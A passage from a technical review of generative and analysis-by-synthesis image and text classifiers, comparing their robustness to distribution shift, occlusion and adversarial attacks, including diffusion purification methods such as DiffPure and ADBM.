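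Li, Kumar and Pathak place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where the generative classifier is better on both, CelebA and CivilComments in the region where each classifier is better on one, and Camelyon17 near the border. But they inferred these positions from the results. Nobody can yet measure a dataset's shortcut strength or noise well enough to predict which kind of classifier will do better on it.

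*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (2024) also predicts that diffusion and classification training learn different features. It analyses data made of a useful signal and useless noise. When neither clearly dominates, classification training learns mainly one or the other, while diffusion training learns both to a similar degree. This supports the claim that generative training is less one-sided, but the diffusion model also learns the noise, so the classifier still has to give the noise little weight.

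### Comparison with pretrained networks

Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every classifier from scratch so that none would benefit from outside data. With only a few thousand photographs, engineers usually start from a network pretrained on a large collection, as Sagawa and colleagues did on the same two datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Classifier | Help from outside the training set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
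|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Li, Kumar and Pathak | None | 32.2% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues | ImageNet pretraining | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Generative classifier | Pretrained image encoder | 79.4% | 69.4% |
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | ImageNet pretraining and group labels | 84.6% | 86.7% |

On Waterbirds, pretraining closes more than half of the gap between ordinary training and the generative classifier. Group DRO does better than the generative classifier on both datasets, but it needs group labels. On CivilComments, *WILDS* reports 56.0% for ordinary training of a pretrained language model and 70.0% for group DRO, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier. These studies chose their settings in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little.

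The generative image classifiers also used outside data, because they model a compressed version of each image, rather than its pixels, and the encoder that produces it was trained on other pictures. Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced this encoder with a simple linear compression computed from each dataset alone. Accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and the results on CelebA improved too, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They concluded that the encoder has no consistent effect. On Waterbirds, though, it accounts for about 18 of the 47 points by which the generative classifier beats ordinary training. The other 29 points are a fair measure of the advantage when neither method has outside data.

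They made one direct comparison with a pretrained network, which they describe as preliminary, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CelebA. Pretraining helped, but the network still had lower worst-group accuracy than generative classifiers with similar ID accuracy. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, some of Miller and colleagues' discriminative networks scored about 95%, more than either generative classifier, but their ID accuracy does not distinguish them from the other networks.

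### Diffusion classifiers on ImageNet

Earlier evidence comes from *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023), which turned a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet into a classifier and compared it with residual networks and vision transformers (ViTs) trained on the same images. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, and ObjectNet contains images of everyday objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

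| Classifier | ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 63.2% | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 65.5% | 39.1% | 4.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2% | 69.6% | 39.9% | 20.8% |
| Diffusion, 256 pixels a side | 77.5% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion, 512 pixels a side | 79.1% | 66.7% | 33.9% | 30.2% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifiers scored 15 to 25 points above the trend for discriminative models. They had no such advantage on the re-collected test set, and on ObjectNet both classifiers scored below a ResNet-50. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that the way ImageNet-A was made could explain the difference. Its photographs were chosen because a discriminative network misclassified them, so a model that makes different mistakes has an advantage even if it is no more robust in general.

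### Zero-shot classification

A text-to-image model takes a caption instead of a class number, so it can classify images without training on labelled examples. This is called zero-shot classification, and CLIP can do it too. With a text-to-image model, each class has a caption, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the classifier picks the class whose caption best helps the model predict the added noise. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2 as a zero-shot classifier alongside a small CLIP network and OpenCLIP, a larger open version.

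| Test set | Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| ObjectNet | 43.4% | 40.0% | 69.2% |

The diffusion classifier beats the small network but does much worse than the large one, which was trained on different data. The researchers also did some tuning, choosing for each dataset whether to average squared or absolute errors. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, likewise found Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen competitive with CLIP.

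Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that many of these test sets are completely out-of-distribution for Stable Diffusion, because almost none of their images would have passed the filters applied to its training data. But ImageNet's test images fail mostly because of their resolution. Only 4.5% are large enough, while 84% pass the filter for visual appeal and 98% pass the filter for explicit content. A small photograph of a dog does not contain a new kind of subject for a model trained on millions of large photographs of dogs.

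The diffusion classifier's clearest advantage was in matching pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". It chose correctly for both pictures of a pair in 38.5% of cases, compared with 33.0% for OpenCLIP, 25% for guessing and 89.5% for people. Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so a better text encoder cannot explain the difference. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* that the advantage depends on the task. Diffusion classifiers did well at judging the positions of objects but not at counting them, and their accuracy varied significantly with the type of image.

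### Shape bias and human-like errors

A generative model might rely on shape more than ordinary networks do if it has to account for a whole object. Clark and Jaini tested this with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin, and reported that their generative classifier relied on shape more than any other model at the time.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, asked whether such models also make the same mistakes as people. They used error consistency, which measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

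κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of images. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Across 17 datasets, Imagen's errors matched people's more closely than any earlier model's did, including those of a discriminative vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. However, two people agreed with each other much more than Imagen agreed with people.

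Some or all of this may come from the training data. Imagen learned from a huge collection of captioned images, and Li, Kumar and Pathak note that the extra data, or diffusion training, could explain the preference for shape. Stable Diffusion is also generative, but its errors were much less human-like than Imagen's, so being generative is not enough to make a model's errors that human-like. Geirhos and Michaelis produced a preference for shape in an ordinary network by training it on stylised images, so a model does not have to be generative to have one. Discriminative networks with a stronger preference for shape also made more human-like errors. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), networks that chose by shape 21%, 35% and 81% of the time had error consistencies with people of about 0.07, 0.10 and 0.20 on pictures with conflicting cues.

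### Is it the generative objective or the denoising?

A generative model that doesn't remove noise helps separate these explanations. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which represents an image as a series of token maps, from coarse to fine, and predicts each map from the coarser ones and the label. They compared it with a diffusion classifier and discriminative networks, all trained on ImageNet, using 100 classes. The last column gives the computation per image in billions of operations.

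| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% | 17 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% | 415,056 |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% | 4,649 |

The autoregressive classifier beat the residual networks on ImageNet-A but had no advantage elsewhere. The diffusion classifier did well on sketches too, and Chen, Inouye and Gao concluded that this strength probably comes from training on noisy images rather than from the generative objective. That strength is relative, as one vision transformer scored 55.2% on sketches. Each shifted test used only about a thousand images, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

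Unlike the diffusion model, the autoregressive model represents an image as tokens. Adding barely visible noise to an image's features changed 69% of its tokens, so the likelihood could change even when the picture looked the same. Averaging over ten slightly noisy versions raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% on ImageNet and from 36.0% to 40.4% on sketches. Further training that penalised high likelihood under wrong labels improved ImageNet accuracy slightly more, but sketch accuracy fell back to 36.0%. Training the model to separate the classes therefore reduced its robustness to a large shift, as one would expect if the argument for generative classifiers is right.

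Results on text also favour denoising. Kasa and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on nine datasets, then corrupted the test texts until the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by 10%.

| Text classifier | Share of tokens deleted | Share of tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
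| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

The autoregressive classifier was the least robust of the three, and with full training data it had a lower F1 score than the encoder. The diffusion model was trained to restore hidden tokens, which is good preparation for damaged text. It fills in a hidden label directly instead of comparing p(x|y) across classes, so it is not a pure test of generative classification. Random damage also differs from a shortcut that stops working, so these results do not contradict the gains on CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues did not test distribution shift.

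### When the background dominates

Having to account for the whole image can also be a weakness. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP on pictures of 20 kinds of object with altered backgrounds.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the name of the object | 97.0% | 99.6% |
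| Conflicting colours | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points when the background conflicted with the object, while OpenCLIP lost 5 to 7. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier lost ten points and OpenCLIP lost almost none. This is probably because the diffusion classifier's scoring rule adds up prediction errors over the whole image. If a caption changes how the model predicts a large background, the errors there can outweigh the errors on a small object.

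Large objects have the same effect. When a caption misnamed the largest object in a scene, the diffusion classifier rejected it 95% of the time. When the caption misnamed a smaller object, and the right caption mentioned the largest one last, the rejection rate fell to 59%. OpenCLIP's rate fell from nearly 100% to 77%. Fathi and colleagues saw the same tendencies in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture. The diffusion classifier's one advantage was that it was less likely to transfer a colour or shape from one object to another, as when a model calls a strawberry yellow because there is a banana beside it.

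These results seem to conflict with those on Waterbirds, where the generative classifier handled unusual backgrounds much better than the networks it was compared with. But those networks were trained on fewer than 5,000 images, whereas here Stable Diffusion was compared with OpenCLIP, which was trained on a very large, varied collection of images. Stable Diffusion had also never been trained on the classification task, so it had no labelled examples from which to learn how reliably each background indicates the class.

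### Cost

For Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 noise samples for each of the two classes, or 200 passes per picture. They consider running diffusion classifiers too compute-intensive to be practical at present, although training one took only about three days on a single graphics card. Classifying text takes much less compute, since the toxicity classifier needs only two passes per comment.

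When there were more classes, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues saved time by testing every class 25 times, then testing only the best five another 225 times each. Classifying one pet image still took 18 seconds, and classifying one ImageNet image, with a thousand possible classes, took about 1,000 seconds.

The autoregressive model allows a more effective shortcut because its coarsest maps contain the overall layout of the image. The first five maps have only 55 of the 680 tokens but are often enough to rule out very different classes. Chen, Inouye and Gao used the first six maps to reduce 100 classes to ten, then used all the maps to choose among those ten. This took about a ninetieth of the diffusion classifier's computation, but still more than 1,000 times as much as a ResNet-50.

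## Recognising objects by fitting parts, pose and shape

Diffusion classifiers add up prediction errors over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. A more ambitious form of analysis by synthesis represents the causes of the image, including which object is present, the camera's viewpoint and what stands in front of the object. Computer graphics turns such a description into a picture, and inverse graphics is the attempt to recover the description from the picture. The description can then account for a hidden wheel or an unusual background, so these need not count against the right label. The ABS model for digits did this only minimally, using eight numbers whose meaning nobody specified.

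### Fitting a shape to features

The direct method is to render a 3D model of the object, compare the rendered image with the photograph pixel by pixel, and adjust the pose until the two match. This works badly when the object could be any member of a category, such as any car. A red car and a blue car in the same pose differ at nearly every pixel. The mismatch also has many local minima where the adjustment gets stuck, and the method needs a detailed 3D model for every variant of a car's body.

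Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, rendered features instead of pixels. They modelled each category as a coarse 3D mesh with a feature vector at each corner. An ordinary convolutional network computes comparable vectors from the photograph, one for each location on a grid. The front wheels of a red car and a blue car produce similar vectors, so one mesh can represent all cars, and even a plain box of roughly the right proportions works well. The mismatch between the rendered vectors and those from the photograph varies smoothly with the pose and usually has one clear minimum, which gradient descent can find.

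NeMo finds the pose of an object whose category is already known. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, extended it into a classifier, which works as follows:

1. For each category, a separately trained network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The classifier places that category's mesh in a starting pose and renders the feature vectors that the object would produce.
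3. It measures the mismatch and adjusts the three angles of the pose by gradient descent to reduce it.
4. It chooses the category with the smallest remaining mismatch.

In its simplest form, the mismatch for a pose m is

Σ min{ ‖fᵢ − θᵢ(m)‖², ‖fᵢ − β‖² } + Σ ‖fⱼ − β‖²

The first sum covers the locations i where the mesh would appear, and the second covers all other locations j. Here f is the vector from the photograph, θ(m) is the rendered vector, and β is a typical vector for anything that isn't the object. The minimum lets the model treat a location as hidden when the object fits it poorly.

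Suppose a hedge hides six of the ten locations that a car covers. At each of the four visible locations, the squared distance is 1 for the car mesh and 3 for the bus mesh. At each hidden location, the hedge looks slightly more like a bus, so the distance is 12 for the car mesh and 9 for the bus mesh. Without the minimum, the total is 76 for the car and 66 for the bus, so the object is classified as a bus. With the minimum and a distance of 4 to β, each hidden location adds only 4 to either total. The totals become 28 for the car and 36 for the bus, so the object is classified as a car.

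The model can identify an object's pose only if a front wheel produces different features from a rear wheel. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the feature extractor to give different parts of the object feature vectors that differ from one another and from the background. But an attacker who can make the extractor produce the wrong features also fools the generative model, as with the deep Bayes classifiers built on VGG16 features.

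### Recognition without the pose

As a classifier, the extended NeMo did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Jesslen and colleagues proposed a different system, NOVUM, which does much better but doesn't fit the pose when it classifies. It represents each category by about 1,100 small 3D Gaussians on the surface of a box, each with a feature vector C. All vectors have length 1, so the product f · C measures their similarity. The score of category y is

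S_y = Σ max{ max f · C, max f · β }

where the sum runs over all locations in the photograph, C ranges over the vectors of category y, and β over a stored collection of background vectors. A wheel counts as evidence for "car" wherever it appears.

The 3D shape matters only during training. The known pose of each training object determines which Gaussian corresponds to which location. Training makes the feature at that location similar to its own Gaussian and different from the background, distant parts of the same object, and all other categories. The comparison with other categories makes the training discriminative, and Jesslen and colleagues consider it crucial to NOVUM's advantage over the extended NeMo.

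The tests used PASCAL3D+, which contains photographs of 12 kinds of man-made object. In its occluded version, pasted objects hide 20% to 80% of each target object. Another dataset, OOD-CV, has real photographs of objects from ten categories with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather.

| Classifier | PASCAL3D+ | Occluded | Corrupted | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 51.4% |
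| Swin-T | 99.4% | 72.4% | 78.9% | 64.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 74.8% | 87.6% | 59.0% |
| NeMo, extended | 88.0% | 48.0% | – | 46.3% |
| NOVUM | 99.5% | 81.6% | 91.3% | 85.2% |

NOVUM's 21-point lead over the best ordinary network on OOD-CV is its most impressive result. Pose labels alone cannot explain it, because the ordinary networks also learned to predict pose. NOVUM's lead on corrupted images is less consistent. It has the best average, but on eight of the 12 corruptions at least one ordinary network did better. On glass blur, for example, ViT-B/16 scored 78.1% and NOVUM 65.7%.

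NOVUM can also estimate the pose after it has chosen a category, by fitting the box much as NeMo does. On the OOD-CV photographs with unusual poses, its estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose in only 24.8% of cases, compared with 50.5% for the ResNet-50. Yet it classified 88.1% of these objects correctly, compared with 61.2% for the ResNet-50. Its robustness to unusual poses therefore doesn't come from working out the pose.

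The exact shape hardly matters either. Accuracy on the most heavily hidden objects was 59.0% with a sphere and 59.2% with the box. With a single feature vector per category, it fell to 44.0%, about the same as the ResNet-50's 45.2%. The improvement seems to come from having many distinct local features, and the 3D box provides an organised way to collect training examples for them.

NOVUM classifies an image in one or two hundredths of a second, so it avoids the slowness of diffusion classifiers. The main obstacle to wider use is that every training photograph must be labelled with a 3D pose. A fixed box also suits cars better than categories whose members vary greatly in shape. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025) replaces NOVUM's many vectors with a small set of averages per category, which makes decisions easier to interpret, but the method still needs pose labels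 for training.

### Partly hidden objects

Compositional networks also combine local parts, but they need only class labels. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) replaced the last layers of ordinary networks with a generative model of their features. The model groups feature vectors into clusters, many of which correspond to recognisable parts, such as the top of a bicycle wheel. Each category has four flat templates, roughly one per viewpoint, that give the probability of each part at each location. As in NeMo, a separate model of occluders can account for any location that the template fits badly.

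They tested these networks on real photographs of vehicles, some partly hidden behind other objects. The table compares an ordinary network, ResNeXt, with its compositional version.

| Training images | ResNeXt, average | Compositional, average | ResNeXt, 60–80% hidden | Compositional, 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobstructed, from PASCAL3D+ | 87.7% | 93.5% | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| Unobstructed, same source as the test | 88.5% | 94.8% | 73.9% | 91.8% |
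| Same source, with pasted occluders | 94.1% | 95.0% | 89.0% | 91.8% |

The compositional network can be trained without images of hidden objects, which is useful because nobody can anticipate every occluder. But most of its advantage disappeared once the ordinary network was trained on such images. The remaining gap of 2.8 points is a difference of two photographs, because the test set has only 73 heavily hidden vehicles. An earlier conference paper, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), had concluded that ordinary networks stay fragile even after training on severe occlusion. In the later tests, this was true of the older VGG-16, which reached 80.8% on the heavily hidden vehicles, but much less true of the ResNeXt. NOVUM's lead on hidden objects might also shrink if the ordinary networks were trained with pasted occluders, which they were not in that comparison.

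The advantage also shrinks with more categories. Kortylewski and colleagues compared their compositional network with a ResNeXt on 100 ImageNet classes, using pasted occluders. The ResNeXt had been trained on images with random patches blanked out. On unobstructed objects, the compositional network scored 94.2% and the ResNeXt 97.1%. Both did poorly with 60% to 80% of the object hidden, when the compositional network scored 16.0% and the ResNeXt 10.5%.

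### Attacks on part-based models

An adversarial patch is a small visible region whose content and position an attacker chooses to cause an error. A compositional network handles it like any other occluder. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested such networks against two black-box attacks. On PASCAL3D+, with one patch covering up to a tenth of the image, the first attack fooled an ordinary VGG16 on 91.6% of the images it had classified correctly, a VGG16 trained on adversarial patches on 34.2%, and the compositional network on 7.8%. The second attack, Sparse-RS, had success rates of 99.6%, 75.4% and 18.0% respectively. The patch-trained network was trained only against a weaker attack, because training against the stronger ones would have taken too much computation.

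German traffic signs were harder because many differ only in a digit. The table shows the results for a Sparse-RS patch covering 1% of the image. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Successful attacks | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.2% | 92.6% | 7% |
| VGG16 trained on patches | 95.5% | 79.4% | 20% |
| Compositional network | 61.7% | 43.9% | 35% |
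| VGG16 first, improved compositional network if unsure | 93.0% | 75.8% | 23% |

The combined system in the last row uses the compositional network only when the VGG16 is less than 95% confident. This restores most of the clean accuracy but loses most of the robustness, probably because an attacker only has to make the VGG16 confident in a wrong label.

Resistance to patches is little evidence of resistance to small perturbations of the whole image. A patch corrupts the features mainly where it lies, so the features elsewhere can still determine the classification. A change of 8/255 in every pixel can shift the features at all locations without making any of them look like an occluder. Cosgrove and colleagues did not test such perturbations or any white-box attack, and Jesslen and colleagues did not attack NOVUM at all. NOVUM should be easy to attack with PGD, because each maximum in its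 score passes the gradient to the vector that currently fits best. Until someone runs this test, NOVUM's results support only a claim about distribution shift.

### Networks with generative feedback

Feedback networks add a path that runs backwards through an ordinary classifier and generates the features of earlier layers from those of later ones, without explicitly modelling parts or pose. They are inspired by predictive coding, a theory in which higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower ones and use the errors to correct themselves.

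Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built such a network, called CNN-F. A first forward pass produces scores for the labels and a record of which units were active. From these, the backward path generates the features g that the network should have computed if its answer were right. The network then moves its actual features h part of the way towards them,

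h ← h + η(g − h)

and classifies again. With η = 0.1, a feature of 2.0 whose generated value is 1.0 becomes 1.9. Training combines the usual cross-entropy with a penalty on the difference between generated and actual features.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the feedback made a network more robust without adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues adversarially trained both CNN-F and an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone.

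| Attack | Ordinary network | CNN-F |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the first pass | 42.3% | 48.9% |
| PGD on the whole loop | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| SPSA on the whole loop | 66.6% | 51.5% |

(The ordinary network has no loop, so its two PGD figures are the same attack.)

The table gives reason to doubt the reported gain of 6.6 points. Against the ordinary network, PGD was far more damaging than SPSA, as expected from an attack with exact gradients. Against the whole CNN-F loop, PGD was barely more damaging than SPSA, and no more damaging than an attack that ignored the feedback. Huang and colleagues explain that the unrolled network is very deep, and that they had to approximate the gradient because some of the loop's operations have no usable derivative. These conditions are known to cause gradient masking, and a better attack on the loop might remove much of the gain.

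Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added feedback to networks that others had already trained on ImageNet. They left the forward weights alone and trained only the backward ones, without labels, to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. If eₙ is the activity of layer n, each round of feedback computes

eₙ ← β · forward(eₙ₋₁) + λ · dₙ + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ − α · ∇E

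where dₙ is the prediction of eₙ from the layer above, E is the error that eₙ makes in predicting the layer below, and ∇E is the gradient of that error with respect to eₙ. With the default settings, 80% of the new value comes from the layer below, 10% from the prediction above and 10% from the old value, followed by a small step (α = 0.01) that reduces the error.

Several rounds of this improved accuracy on images with random noise. The reconstructions also moved closer to the clean originals, even though the backward weights had been trained only on clean images. On the 19 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the default settings helped with noise, but the mean corruption error fell only after tuning. With residual networks, Choksi and colleagues could always improve robustness to one type of noise by tuning for it, but they struggled to find settings that worked for all types. Tuning for one type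 requires knowing which corruption to expect.

Choksi and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 1,000 images that the networks classified correctly at every round. The feedback usually made the attacks less successful, with some exceptions. But a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness. Choksi and colleagues describe the networks as far from state-of-the-art defences.

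## Generative models that assist an ordinary classifier

A generative model can help an ordinary network resist attacks without producing the label itself. It can clean each image before the network classifies it, supply extra images for adversarial training, or guide the features the network learns.

### Purifying the input

Adversarial purification uses a generative model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The method relies on the off-manifold conjecture that attacks move images away from natural images. If they do, a model of natural images should be able to move them back. The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier can be built without assuming any particular kind of attack.

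Defense-GAN and PixelDefend, both from 2018, are early purifiers. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a short random code into an image. Defense-GAN searches for the code whose image is closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier. PixelDefend uses an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and makes small changes to the input's pixels to make the image more probable under that model.

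The purification steps in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN have no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues computed a substitute as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This attack broke PixelDefend but succeeded only partly against Defense-GAN. However, they also found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, and a perfect search for the generator's closest match would leave those unchanged.

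Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blamed such failures partly on weak generative models and proposed using a diffusion model instead. Their method, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. It mixes the input x with random noise ε, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε.
2. It runs the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero, removing noise in many small steps and adding a little fresh noise along the way.
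3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. But too much noise destroys the object, so the noise level must be a compromise. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is step 100 of 1,000, where α is about 0.9.

Noise at that level does not hide a full-sized perturbation, so the defence depends mostly on the denoising steps. If colour values run from −1 to 1, a perturbation of 8/255 of the range changes each value by at most 0.063, much less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.32. But these small changes add up to a length of as much as 3.3 in a single direction, and the noise's component in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32.

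### How DiffPure's robust accuracy fell

DiffPure had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Nie and colleagues claimed that it improved on adversarial training by up to 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet.

*DiffAttack* (2023) presents an attack designed for diffusion purifiers and attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the original one. It needs little memory, but numerical errors make the gradient inexact. Later attackers stored only some of the intermediate results and recomputed the rest, which takes longer but gives the full gradient.

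The table shows results that *ADBM* collected for DiffPure, all at 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient computed as if the purifier did nothing | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint method | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, full gradient | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim (2023), closer approximation of the gradient | 51.13% |
| *ADBM*, full gradient, more steps and random draws | 45.83% |

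The attack in the last row takes 200 steps and averages the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. Each draw uses 100 denoising steps, so attacking a single image takes 400,000 runs of the diffusion network. Doubling the number of steps or draws did not lower the accuracy further.

AutoAttack was much less effective than plain PGD, even with full gradients and the same averaging. A faster version of DiffPure kept 62.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD. AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to its progress, and random variation in the purifier's output may disrupt this adjustment. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a defence using randomness is robust.

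The first row of the table is another reason to doubt the Robust Diffusion Classifier, whose full version was tested only against attacks that used this kind of substituted gradient.

### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that DiffPure moves perturbed images further from the clean originals, so its remaining robustness can't be explained by bringing them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards, and a measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80. The distance increased with every attack and sampling method they tried, and also on ImageNet.

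Most of this movement is due to chance. Purifying the same image with different random draws moved it in very different directions, with an average correlation of 0.22. Purifying slightly different versions of an image with the same draws gave a correlation of 0.93. With fixed draws, purification also brought these versions closer together, reducing their typical distance from their common centre from 1.00 to 0.24.

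Liu and Wei define the compression rate as the distance after purification divided by the distance before it. The rate correlates closely with robustness when the attacker knows the random draws, as the table shows for DiffPure's standard sampling method on CIFAR-10.

| Noise level (step) | Compression rate | Robust accuracy, fixed draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% |
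| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% |

A compression rate of 0.23 reduces a perturbation of 8/255 to the equivalent of about 1.8/255. Liu and Wei measured how often perturbations of each size fool the classifier without the purifier, and used this to predict a robust accuracy of 26.0% at step 100, close to the measured 23.7%. So the purifier shrinks the perturbation but leaves the classifier as fragile as before.

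To explain the compression, they considered images that follow a multidimensional Gaussian distribution. A small step of size h towards higher density multiplies a displacement by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the images in that direction. With h = 0.01, ten steps leave about 90% of a displacement in a direction with variance 1, but only about 0.1% in a direction with variance 0.02. The purifier thus removes changes in directions where images hardly vary but mostly preserves changes in other directions. This helps against off-manifold perturbations but does little against adversarial examples that lie on the manifold.

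Much of DiffPure's measured robustness comes from randomness. In Liu and Wei's tests, it kept 71.9% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random draws. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the same change reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. They argue that attackers can't overcome the randomness by averaging over draws, because the resulting perturbation is optimised against the average purifier, while the test uses a single draw.

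It is debatable which figure is right. The 23.7% figure may be too pessimistic for a system that keeps its random draws secret, because an attacker who cannot predict them has a harder task. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs only one draw on which the defence fails. Part of the gap also comes from weak attacks. Liu and Wei's own averaged attack left 59.3% accuracy, whereas the attack in *ADBM*, which used more computation, left 45.83%.

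### Training the purifier against attacks

A standard diffusion model learns to restore clean images from noisy ones, so nothing in its training teaches it to remove an adversarial perturbation. *ADBM* fine-tunes the model for this, in three stages that repeat throughout training:

1. PGD searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier fail after purification. The classifier's weights stay fixed.
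2. The training algorithm adds noise to the image, along with part of the perturbation. At the highest noise level it includes the whole perturbation, and at zero noise none of it.
3. The diffusion model learns to recover the clean image from this mixture.

This method applies adversarial training to the purifier instead of the classifier, and takes about a tenth as many training steps as the original diffusion model. With five denoising steps, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.2% for DiffPure to 47.7%, while clean accuracy was almost unchanged (92.5% and 91.9%).

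The fine-tuned purifier also works with classifiers it was not trained with. Averaged over three kinds of attack, a smaller network had 52.9% robust accuracy with this purifier and 53.1% with one fine-tuned for that network. Some other attempts to improve DiffPure made it worse. One version, which guides the denoising to keep the result close to the input, had only 22.1% accuracy under the same L∞ attack.

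### Generating more training images

Generated images have contributed more to the current robustness records than purification has. To see why robust training needs so much data, suppose that each input has 10,000 entries and a label y of +1 or −1. Entry i is normally distributed with mean yθᵢ and standard deviation 10, where each θᵢ is an unknown +1 or −1. A classifier that used the true values of θᵢ would almost never be wrong, even if an attacker could change each entry by 0.5.

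The learner estimates each θᵢ by averaging yxᵢ over the training examples and uses the estimates as weights.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

With ten examples, the typical error in a weight is 3.2, more than three times the true value. These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, but an attacker can match each change to the sign of its weight, so the errors add up. With a hundred examples, the weights are accurate enough for the classifier to withstand this attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a similar problem, every learning method needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate.

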